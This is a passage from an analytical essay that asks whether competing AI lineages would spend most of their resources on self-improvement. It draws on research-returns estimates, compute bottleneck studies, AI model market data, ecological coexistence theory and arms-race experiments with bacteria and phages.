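Neither number can go straight into the formula for a self-improving AI system, because a better system can take over more of the research on its successor. Chips became millions of times better, but the people designing them did not. If AI research became harder at the economy-wide rate, β would be 3.1 without any help from the AI system and 2.1 if research speed rose in proportion to the system's capability. The best share would be 24% in the first case and 32% in the second.

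Even the 3.1 is doubtful, because Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found remarkably weak statistical evidence that the usual measure of research input affects economy-wide productivity. They turned to software, where the results of research are easier to measure. Their measure, the returns to research (R), is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research input over time. With researchers of fixed ability, β is 1/R.

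If AI systems do the research and their research speed rises in proportion to their capability, β falls to 1/R − 1. The best share is then R if R is below 1, and otherwise as close to 1 as the length of the contest allows. If better AI systems don't speed research up, because experiments limit its pace, β stays at 1/R and the best share is R/(1 + R). The table applies both rules to the estimates from Erdil and colleagues. For every field except chess, they give a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability.

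| Field | Returns (R) | Best share if better AI speeds up research in proportion | Best share if experiments are the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.825 | 83% | 45% |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 82% to near 100% | 45% to 71% |
| Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 46% to near 100% | 31% to 79% |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | 1.28 to 6.90 | near 100% | 56% to 87% |
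| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 | 25% to near 100% | 20% to 76% |

Software therefore supports Land's argument much better than bacteria or the wider economy do. For logic solvers, the whole range of estimated returns lies above 1. For three other fields the range includes 1, so the data don't show whether returns are high enough to justify devoting nearly all resources to improvement. For chess, the field with the best data, estimated returns are slightly below 1.

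Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, made a similar estimate for AI software as a whole in August 2025. They used a central value of 1.2 for R, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and assumed that returns would fall as software neared its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent runaway improvement, though it relies on limited data and simplified models.

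### Whether experiments hold research back

The table's last two columns differ by almost 40 percentage points for chess, and the difference depends on whether clever researchers can do without experiments. AI developers test most new ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. Better AI researchers could keep speeding up if they could get the same answers from a few small experiments, but if every idea needed a large test, even a million brilliant researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computers.

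Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves according to

dA/dt = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ,

where K is research compute and L is the labour of human or AI researchers. θ is a constant, φ captures how past progress affects the next step, and λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The function F combines compute and labour, and its elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one can replace the other.

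If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, and explosive improvement requires φ + λ > 1. If σ is below 1, compute eventually limits research however many AI researchers there are, and explosive improvement requires φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers is enough to cause an explosion.

They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys much more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and labor are probably good substitutes. Their estimate was 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices goes with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee.

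But the models that companies wanted to test were also growing. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments at close to the scale of the largest models. The cost of these experiments had risen faster than wages, yet companies kept paying for them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is effectively zero. If that estimate is right, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

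The data aren't enough to tell which of the two versions is right. There are 27 yearly observations from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had no measurements of research compute over time. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, because OpenAI had reportedly spent in that ratio in 2024. If the ratio changed much, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

In a possible middle case, labour and compute matter equally and each can partly replace the other. Research speed then rises with the square root of the researchers' capability. For chess-like returns with λ at 1, β is about 0.71 and the best share is about 58%.

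Hard-to-automate tasks can have a similar effect. Suppose AI does half of a 100-day project ten times faster and can't help with the rest. The project takes 55 days, and even infinitely fast AI would only cut it to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates efficiency gains, which let the same computers do more of the work that AI can already do, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. The remaining human tasks limit how much efficiency gains alone can speed up research. That model leaves out experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes them, along with shortages of data, human labour and the compute to run AI researchers, any of which can weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research.

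Human work still matters at OpenAI. The company's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how well coding agents do research work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

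In its September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort, and compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink. The report also describes something close to a natural experiment in August, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons and the computing devoted to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week. Researchers offset about 85% of the decline by using the freed machines for other models. If people had been the main limit, more of those machines would probably have stood idle. A single week at one company is weak evidence, but it fits a shortage of compute better than a shortage of labour.

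### Recent acceleration

Progress at one leading developer has nevertheless sped up. METR, an AI evaluation group, had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI's own contribution to research was probably the main reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR observed no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration.

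This is the best current evidence for the feedback Land describes. Outsiders can't examine it closely, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that research labour must speed up about tenfold to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

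Doubling speed with ten times the labour is a steeply diminishing return to adding one input while the others stay fixed. β describes how much harder research gets as capability rises, which is a separate effect, and a lineage can face both. The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't measure β, because the company's computing power was also growing rapidly. Even with a positive β, progress could stay fast for some time if compute grew fast enough.

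The same difficulty affects estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithmic efficiency was rising about sixfold a year, or nearly 2.6 doublings. R would seem to be 2.6 if research input doubled once in that year, but under 0.9 if it doubled three times. Erdil and colleagues warn that dividing one growth rate by the other this way can exaggerate returns, and probably did so substantially for chess.

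The choice of output measure also matters. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. It is a consistent measure, but it misses everything the model gains from later reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at science and coding. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

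### What developers spend on research

AI developers already divide their computing between improving their models and serving customers, and the split gives a rough idea of how much they think is worth devoting to improvement. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts 2025 spending on cloud computing at $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic. Most of Anthropic's spending went to research and training.

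*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it again went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. In the model, spending two-thirds on improvement would be right if β were 0.5.

We shouldn't infer β from this, however. Investors pay for part of the research in the hope of later profits, so Anthropic doesn't have to support itself on the third that earns money. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The growth models predict that a young lineage with a long future will spend heavily on improvement first, and the same company might spend far less on it later.

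Customers already limit what Anthropic can spend. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's compute costs came to 58% of revenue in the third quarter.

Anthropic's AI systems use a much smaller share of its compute to improve their successors than the company as a whole does. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That would be about 8% of all its compute if research took about two-thirds of the total that week.

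Anthropic is also weak evidence about which companies survive, because it is a single company that has done well so far. Mehmet Ugur, Eshref Trushin and Edna Solomon avoided this problem in a 2016 study of 37,930 British firms that did research between 1998 and 2012, many of which failed. They compared how long the firms lasted with their research intensity, which is research spending relative to firm size.

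The relationship was an inverted U. Firms that spent more on research tended to survive longer up to a point, beyond which higher spending went with shorter survival. A firm in trouble may have high research spending relative to its sales because its sales have collapsed, so the falling side of the curve doesn't necessarily mean that research shortened survival. Survival also isn't the same as fitness, since a firm can last for decades without growing. Still, the curve has the shape that a best share below 1 would produce, and it comes from thousands of competitors in real markets.

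Ugur, Trushin and Solomon also found that firms that did research lasted longer in industries dominated by a few companies, and that all firms tended to fail sooner where the typical competitor spent heavily on research. A research budget that is enough for a firm to survive in one market could therefore be too little in another.

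## Niches and whether different AI systems can coexist

A company with a small research budget may survive for a long time if it doesn't compete for the same customers as the companies that spend the most. Ecologists similarly study when a stronger species drives out a weaker competitor and when both persist. If one type of AI system could win everywhere, its improvement share would become the standard, but separate niches could each favour a different share.

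### One limiting resource

According to the competitive exclusion principle, two types that depend on the same single resource can't coexist indefinitely at steady numbers. Even a slight advantage eventually lets one displace the other. The ecologist David Tilman proposed the R* rule to predict which one wins. A type's R* is the resource level at which its births balance its deaths. As a population grows, it uses up the resource until only that level is left, and any rival that needs more dies out.

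Suppose that type A can grow at a rate of up to 1.0 a day and type B at up to 0.6, and that each loses 0.2 a day to deaths. A needs 8 units of the resource to reach half its top rate, and B needs only 2. Let μ be the top rate, K the amount needed for half of it and m the death rate. If growth at resource level R is μR/(K + R), then

R* = mK/(μ − m),

which gives 2 for A and 1 for B. With 20 units available, A grows faster. But B keeps growing until it has reduced the resource to 1 unit, and at that level A's births can't make up for its deaths. Experiments with plankton have often confirmed that the type able to live on the least wins, even if another does better when the resource is plentiful.

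For programs that have to earn their keep, paid work can play the part of the resource. Say that a copy costs c a day to run, could do k jobs a day, and spends a share x of its time on self-improvement. It breaks even when the price of a job is

p* = c / [(1 − x)k].

As copies multiply and compete for work, the price falls until only the type with the lowest p* can afford to run. To break even at the same price, a lineage that spends 90% of its time on improvement must be five times as capable as a rival that spends 50%, and ten times as capable as one that spends nothing. Research may well raise k by that much, and investors can cover the losses for a while, but the most capable lineage need not have the lowest p*.

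### When rare types recover

Two types can coexist on two resources only if each has the lower R* for one of them. More generally, *Integrating movement ecology with biodiversity research* explains that a uniform place should hold no more coexisting species than it has limiting factors. Those factors can include food, predators and changes in the weather.

*Coevolution of competing Callosobruchus species does not stabilize coexistence* summarises the ecologist Peter Chesson's condition for coexistence, which covers all these cases. Every species must be able to increase when it is rare. This requires each species to limit its own growth more than it limits the growth of the others, so that a common species leaves room for a rare one.

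*Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* puts the test into a formula. Let r be how fast a type grows without competitors, and let each a be how much one individual slows another's growth. Type A, living alone, settles at a population of r_A/a_AA. A few newcomers of type B then grow at a rate of

r_B − a_BA (r_A/a_AA),

where a_BA is the effect of each A on B. Both types persist if each one's rate is positive when it is the newcomer.

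Suppose r is 1 for A and 0.8 for B, each type's effect on itself is 1, and its effect on the other is 0.6. A rare B grows at 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and a rare A at 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, so the weaker type survives. If the two overlap more and the effect on each other rises to 0.9, a rare B shrinks at a rate of 0.1 and disappears. B also disappears if the effect stays at 0.6 but A improves until its r is 1.5. A niche therefore can't protect a weaker competitor from a rival that improves enough, even if the two become no more similar.

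Chesson distinguished two kinds of mechanism that help weaker competitors persist, and *On the Sympatric Evolution and Evolutionary Stability of Coexistence by Relative Nonlinearity* defines both. Equalizing mechanisms make competitors more evenly matched, which slows exclusion. Stabilizing mechanisms raise a type's fitness when it becomes rare, which can prevent exclusion. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* reports a laboratory test on two species of phytoplankton that used different colours of light. This difference could help them coexist when they were equally good at competing for phosphorus. When they competed for nitrogen, it could not prevent the weaker species from being excluded, because the gap in ability was much larger.

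### Still flasks and shaken flasks

Niches can also open up in an experiment that starts with only one type. In work reported in 1998, Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the bacterium Barnett's team later used to study evolvability, in flasks of broth. They left some flasks still and shook others.

In the still flasks, the single starting strain evolved into three forms. *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* describes the original smooth form staying in the broth, the "wrinkly spreader" building a mat at the surface, and the "fuzzy spreader" apparently living at the bottom, where there is little oxygen. Later work found that the fuzzy form actually builds rafts at the surface that keep collapsing. In the shaken flasks, where every part of the broth was the same, one form remained. Shaking also removed diversity from populations that already had it.

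This is good evidence that the niches caused the diversity, because Rainey and Travisano changed the niches and kept the bacteria and food the same. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* notes that the bacteria reliably diversify within seven days, but that only about 10% of 1,000 yeast populations split into coexisting types in a similar experiment.

As in Barnett's tubes, the bacteria partly made their own niches by using up oxygen. *New Insights into the Effects of Several Environmental Parameters* attributes this oxygen depletion to the first colonists. But later arrivals have fewer niches open to them. *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* reports that diversification was slower when a second species shared the flask, and cites earlier work in which natural microbial communities left *P. fluorescens* fewer niches to evolve into.

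### Two lineages on one sugar

In one of Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli*, two lineages had appeared by generation 6,500 and have coexisted ever since. Exclusion would seem likely in these populations, because he shakes the flasks and supplies a single sugar, glucose. Lenski's group named the two lineages L and S, after the large and small colonies they form on a plate.

Daniel Rozen and Lenski explained in 2000 how the pair persists. L grows faster on glucose but releases acetate as waste, and S does better once the glucose has run out, partly by eating the acetate. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* describes how each recovers when it is rare. If L becomes too common, it produces more acetate, which feeds S. If S becomes too common, each S cell gets less acetate, and L gains ground while the glucose lasts. *Metabolic modelling in a dynamic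 evolutionary framework predicts adaptive diversification of bacteria* later reported a direct test of the chemistry, which found acetate in the fluid left by an L strain after a day's growth and none after an S strain had grown in that fluid.

A single strain that was best at both jobs could have replaced the two lineages. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports that none did in more than 14,000 generations, although both lineages kept evolving. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* reports that nine of the twelve populations evolved two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations.

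This is consistent with the principle of competitive exclusion, because acetate is a second resource, though it isn't in the recipe for the broth. A fast-growing type can support other types with what it leaves unused, so we can't tell how many types of AI system an economy will support just by counting the resources that go into it.

### Models at different prices

AI systems already vary widely in price. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores them on an index of nine tests and measures the cost of an average task. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives these figures for the current leader, and its *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives them for several cheaper models.

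| Model | Developer | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | $26.54 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 33 | $0.60 |

Fable costs about 190 times as much per task as Ember. The gap in ability depends on the kind of work. Ember matches Muse Wonder on a test of automating business tasks, but answers 21% of questions correctly on a knowledge test, compared with 35% for Haiku.

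A rough calculation shows how such models could divide the market. Suppose that the index were a success rate, which it is not, so that Ember completed 36% of tasks, Wonder 44% and Fable 65%. A buyer who gains V dollars from a completed task should choose the model that maximizes V times its success rate, minus its cost. Ember is then the best choice for tasks worth less than about $85, Wonder only for those worth between about $85 and $93, and Fable for those worth more.

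Anthropic could eliminate that band with one price cut. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company reduced its price per token by 20% when it released Fable 5.2. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write.) If Fable's cost per task fell by another 20%, Wonder would not be the best choice at any value of V. Ember's position at the cheap end is much safer, because it would still be the best choice for tasks worth less than about $9 even if Fable's cost fell to a tenth of its present level.

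Buyers may also gain nothing from the extra ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks Fable won't be noticeably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long work.

### How buyers divide their work

Usage data are a better guide to whether models can coexist than the number of models on offer, since some of those models may be in decline. The largest public source of such data is OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes its customers' requests to hundreds of models.

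In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter. Open models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, had reached about a third of usage by late 2025. A year earlier, two DeepSeek models had accounted for over half of the open share. By late 2025, no open model had more than a quarter of that share, and five to seven models divided most of it. The researchers conclude that developers increasingly combine several models. They have an interest in that conclusion because they work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter.

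*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that no model led in every kind of work. Programmers chose models close to the best available, while people using AI for role-play and translation mostly chose much weaker ones. Overall, models well below the best in ability handled at least 90% of tokens.

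Individual firms divided their work much less. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave over 90% of their work to a single model. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that firms are trying out alternatives rather than regularly assigning different tasks to different models. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, earlier found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. But OpenRouter and Azure serve different customers, and Azure offered a limited range of models.

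Firms that each use one model can still support many models between them, just as a caterpillar that eats one plant doesn't prevent other caterpillars from eating other plants. Coexistence depends more on where a new model's users come from. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mainly took usage from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies' models. If we treat a company's successive models as a lineage, this is close to Chesson's condition, because the lineage limits itself more than it limits its rivals.

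This evidence is only suggestive, though, because the market was growing very fast. In a growing market, even a weak competitor can grow, and exclusion may not show until growth slows. The lead also changed hands every few months, with Anthropic, Google and xAI each holding it at some point in 2025. Close rivals would trade places like that whether or not they had separate niches.

Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis have since published a newer version of the study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a passage saying that firms used falling prices to switch to more capable models. The median token went to a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year, on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' index. So demand for a given level of ability may not last, and a cheap model can have a secure place in the market only if its developer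 keeps improving it.

### What could keep niches apart

The case for lasting niches starts with cost, because most tasks are not worth spending $26 on. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, presents an economic model in which cost divides buyers in a similar way to the calculation above. In it, low-value users adopt cheap open models, high-value users stay with premium ones, and the premium company cuts its prices for the users in between.

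Speed is a separate advantage. Fable takes about 44 minutes to complete an average task on the index, and Ember takes about three, according to TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026). A voice assistant that took 44 minutes to answer would be useless, however good the answer was. Anthropic sells a faster mode of Fable that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price per token, so some customers evidently pay for speed alone.

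Some buyers also pay heavily for privacy. Meta charges $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for its model Muse Spark 1.3. OpenRouter also lists a version for $0.10 and $0.20, but Meta may use those users' prompts to improve its products. The ordinary version is about 12 times as expensive for input and 21 times for output, though Meta may have other reasons for the discount. Buyers who trust no outside company can run an open model on their own machines. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) describes one such model, which came within a point of a DeepSeek model about 60 times its size. In a test by Artificial Analysis (2026), a laptop running the Qwen model completed a set of agent tasks in under 19 minutes.

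Regulation could create the most durable niches. If the law forbids a hospital to send patients' records abroad, a foreign model can't win that hospital's business by becoming more intelligent. In Chesson's formula, the law reduces the foreign model's effect on local models to nearly zero, so it can't displace them, however capable it becomes. The niche would disappear if the foreign company opened a local data centre or the law changed.

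Learning a firm's rules and records can give a specialised model an advantage, but a general model can read the same documents. In Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), the storage company Box reports that Ember can check a contract clause by clause against a firm's negotiating rules. This is a customer's endorsement on a launch page, but it describes an ordinary use of such models. Local knowledge protects the firm that owns the documents, but it doesn't protect a specialised model if any model can read them.

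### Shared chips and general models

The argument against coexistence starts from shared resources, since nearly all AI systems run on similar chips and use the same supply of electricity. Two systems that serve different customers may still be unable to coexist if both must rent the same machines.

Suppose a general model earns $5 for each hour it uses a chip to write code, and a translation model earns $3. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, both models can afford it. If a shortage pushes the rent to $4, the translation model has to stop, even though no other system has become better at translation. A shortage of chips would therefore eliminate the niches that earn the least per chip-hour. The survivors would not always be the most intelligent systems, since a small model that needs little computing per task can earn a lot per chip-hour from low-priced tasks. New hardware relieves shortages.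 Artificial Analysis found that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system could handle up to 5.7 times as much work per megawatt as its GB300.

AI systems that share chips can still coexist, because each market has a limited number of customers. Once the general model has taken all the coding work that pays $5, its next hour might earn only $2. It would then stop outbidding the translation model for chips. Chips and customers both limit these systems, much as glucose and acetate both limit Lenski's bacteria.

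A stronger objection is that one model can serve many markets. Chess programs and translation programs used to have almost nothing in common, but all the models in the table can write code, read contracts and translate. They differ much more in price and ability than in the subjects they cover. As with the generalists and specialists on a Pareto front, a general model wins if it loses little ability in each task by covering them all. Current models seem close to this, though Demirer and colleagues found that users often preferred equally capable models for different uses.

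The developer of a leading model can also release cheaper versions of it through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Doubleword's *meta-models/Muse-Glimmer-30B* describes a model that Meta distilled from Muse Spark to run on consumer hardware. According to TrustList, Meta also says that Ember was the first model it trained using Muse Wonder Full, its most capable model. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* gives Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 37 on the index. Ember scores 36, and Meta released it two months later at less than an eighth of the price.

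In this way one lineage can fill several niches, as the single strain of *Pseudomonas* did in the still flasks. Cheap and expensive models would continue to coexist, but they would all belong to the same company. That outcome would still suit Land's argument, because a lineage that invested heavily in its best model could pass the gains down to cheaper ones and displace rivals that had never tried to compete at the top.

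The November figures don't show this happening yet. Anthropic has the most capable model, but its cheap model costs about three times as much per task as Meta's for the same score. Meta leads at the bottom of the market, while its Muse Wonder is 21 points behind Fable. Having the most capable model evidently didn't give Anthropic the lowest costs for cheap models, although it may not have tried as hard there. Rivals can also copy a leader's advances, which may keep several companies close together at the top. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six developers had a model scoring above 50 on the index then in use, up from two in early June. In Chesson's terms, copying makes rivals more equal but doesn't give any of them a niche.

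### Signs that niches are closing

The most informative evidence is where a new model's users come from. Suppose a company with 30% of the market releases a new model. If buyers see all companies' models as interchangeable, about 30% of the usage it takes from existing models should come from the company's own older models and 70% from its rivals' models. If 80% comes from its own older models, the company has a largely separate niche. A fall from 80% towards 30% over several releases would show that the niches were merging.

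Researchers would need to separate this from habit. Customers may stay with a company because switching is a nuisance, and the figure would then overstate how distinct the niches are. OpenRouter is a good place to look because its customers can change models with little effort. But its users are disproportionately young technology firms, and programming makes up nearly half of the usage, so repeating the measurement on Azure or another large cloud would be a useful check.

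Closing niches should also be visible in the rankings for each kind of work. At the end of 2025, different models led in programming, role-play and translation. If one company's models came to lead in all of them at every price, and its rivals kept losing customers even as they became rare, the conditions for coexistence would have failed. A rival with a real niche should recover at some point, because customers whom the leader serves badly would still need an alternative.

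## When rivals improve too: arms races and copying

A separate niche protects a weaker competitor only until its rival improves enough to overwhelm it. If rivals never stop improving, a lineage may have to keep improving just to hold its position. This is the strongest biological reason to expect endless self-improvement. But rivals can also copy one another's improvements, which spares them most of the work of finding their own.

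### The Red Queen

In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen examined how long related species had lasted in the fossil record, in groups ranging from single-celled foraminifera to mammals. If adaptation made species steadily safer, those with a long history should die out less often. Van Valen found that the chance of extinction within a group was roughly constant, however long its members had already existed. If each member has the same chance δ of dying out in every million years, the number left from an original N₀ after t million years is

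N(t) = N₀e^(−δt).

With δ at 0.1, half of them disappear in about seven million years, and half of the rest in the next seven.

Van Valen's explanation was that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are evolving too. When one species improves, it makes life harder for others, whose own improvements then cancel its gain. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is. In *Running with the Red Queen*, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) describe the hypothesis as one in which species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, yet their average fitness doesn't change.

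The fossil record supports this only weakly. Biologists soon disputed whether extinction rates are constant, and changes in climate can also kill off well-adapted species. Better evidence comes from pairs of enemies that biologists can watch directly.

In 1979, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described such contests as arms races and pointed out that the two sides often have different amounts at stake. A fox that loses a chase misses a meal, but a rabbit that loses dies, so selection for speed acts more strongly on rabbits. Dawkins and Krebs also suggested that one side may wipe out the other or reach its own best design at the other's expense, both may settle on a compromise, or the race may go in cycles.

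A small model, built for this argument, shows how an arms race affects the improvement share. Two lineages compete for a fixed amount of work and win it in proportion to x^m, where x is each one's improvement share and m measures how much a lead counts. Each can use only the remaining 1 − x to turn work into copies, so the first lineage's fitness is

W₁ = (1 − x₁)x₁^m / (x₁^m + x₂^m).

Both lineages' fitnesses have the same denominator, so the lineage with the larger (1 − x)x^m gains on the other. The best share x is therefore m/(1 + m), which is 50% if m is 1 and 80% if m is 4.

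Suppose m is 4 and both lineages start by spending 10% on improvement, which gives each a fitness of 0.45. If one raises its share to 20%, it leaves about 14 times as many copies as the other, so the other has to respond. The race stops when both spend 80%. Each then has a fitness of only 0.1, down from 0.45, but neither can cut back without falling behind.

Even in an arms race, a relentless self-improver loses. A lineage that spends 95% of its resources on improvement wins most of the work from a rival that spends 80%, but it leaves only half as many copies. For 95% to be the best share, m would have to be 19, so spending a tenth more on improvement would win six times as much work. An arms race can push improvement well past the point where it benefits anyone, but it pushes the share close to 100% only if a tiny lead wins almost all the work.

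### Viruses against evolving bacteria

Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues (2010), in *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, tested whether an evolving enemy speeds up evolution. They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage, a virus that infects it. In six tubes, they moved both to fresh broth every two days, so each could adapt to the other. In another six, they kept only the phages at each transfer and added more of the original bacteria, so only the phages could evolve.

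After 12 transfers, the phages that had faced evolving bacteria were about twice as far genetically from their ancestor as those that had faced unchanging bacteria. They had mutations at an average of 53 sites, compared with 38. The extra changes were concentrated in four genes that probably help the phage attach to a bacterium. Phage numbers were similar under both conditions, so population size doesn't explain the difference.

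The phages raised on unchanging bacteria couldn't infect any of the bacteria that had been evolving, as the Red Queen hypothesis predicts for a lineage that hasn't kept up with its enemies' evolution. The phages that did keep up adapted in different ways from tube to tube. Differences between tubes accounted for 45% of the genetic variation among phages that had faced evolving bacteria, but only 6% among those raised on unchanging bacteria. Paterson and colleagues also found that the phages from different tubes could infect different sets of bacteria.

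*Genomic and phenotypic signatures of bacteriophage coevolution with the phytopathogen Pseudomonas syringae* reports a similar experiment with a bacterium that attacks plants. Phages again accumulated more mutations when their hosts could evolve. They also became better at suppressing bacteria, particularly those they had evolved alongside. Much of what they gained was therefore adaptation to particular hosts rather than the general ability lumpenspace has in mind.

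Some arms races end quickly because one side wins. In early experiments, mostly with *E. coli*, bacteria and phages went through half to one and a half cycles of defence and counter-defence, according to *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*. The bacteria then evolved a resistance that the phages never overcame. A bacterium can become resistant by losing the surface molecule a phage attaches to, while the phage has to evolve a way to attach to something else. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* (Dennehy, 2012) cites an estimate by Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin that a suitable phage mutant would take more than seven years to appear in one such culture.

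### When escalation slows

*Pseudomonas* and its phage can keep coevolving for much longer. Hall and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, followed them beyond the usual short experiments. At first, the bacteria evolved to resist more and more phages, and the phages evolved to infect more and more bacteria. This escalation then slowed, and fluctuating selection became more important.

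Under fluctuating selection, the fittest type depends on which enemies are common. Bacteria that resist the most common phage spread until another phage becomes common, and then different bacteria have the advantage. Both populations keep changing, but the bacteria don't come to resist a wider range of phages, and the phages don't come to infect a wider range of bacteria.

Hall and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the growing disadvantages of being a generalist. A lack of suitable mutations could have had the same effect, but Dennehy points out that some populations did produce bacteria that resisted every phage and phages that infected every bacterium. These universal types still didn't take over. Resistance often reduces a bacterium's growth because the surface molecule it altered or lost had another use.

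If that explanation is right, escalation should last longer where resistance does less harm. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, compared populations in rich broth with populations in broth with a tenth of the nutrients. They froze samples as the populations evolved, then tested phages from each period against bacteria from earlier and later ones, in 14,400 combinations for each population. In an arms race, phages should do better against past bacteria than future ones. Five of the six populations in rich broth showed this pattern, but only two of the six in poor broth did.

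Lopez Pascua and colleagues give two reasons. Scarce food makes resistance more harmful. It also keeps populations small, so bacteria meet phages less often and benefit less from resisting them. In soil, where resistance harms bacteria much more than in laboratory broth, selection fluctuated from the start.

Theoretical results are similar. According to *Red Queens and ESS*, models of predators and prey predict endless escalation when a more extreme trait is always better and nothing limits its growth. Without such traits, they predict a standstill. The argument from arms races therefore can't establish that more self-improvement is always an advantage, because its prediction of endless escalation already assumes something very similar. When selection fluctuates, a lineage has to keep changing, but it doesn't have to keep increasing its capability or its improvement share.

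### Programs that fight each other

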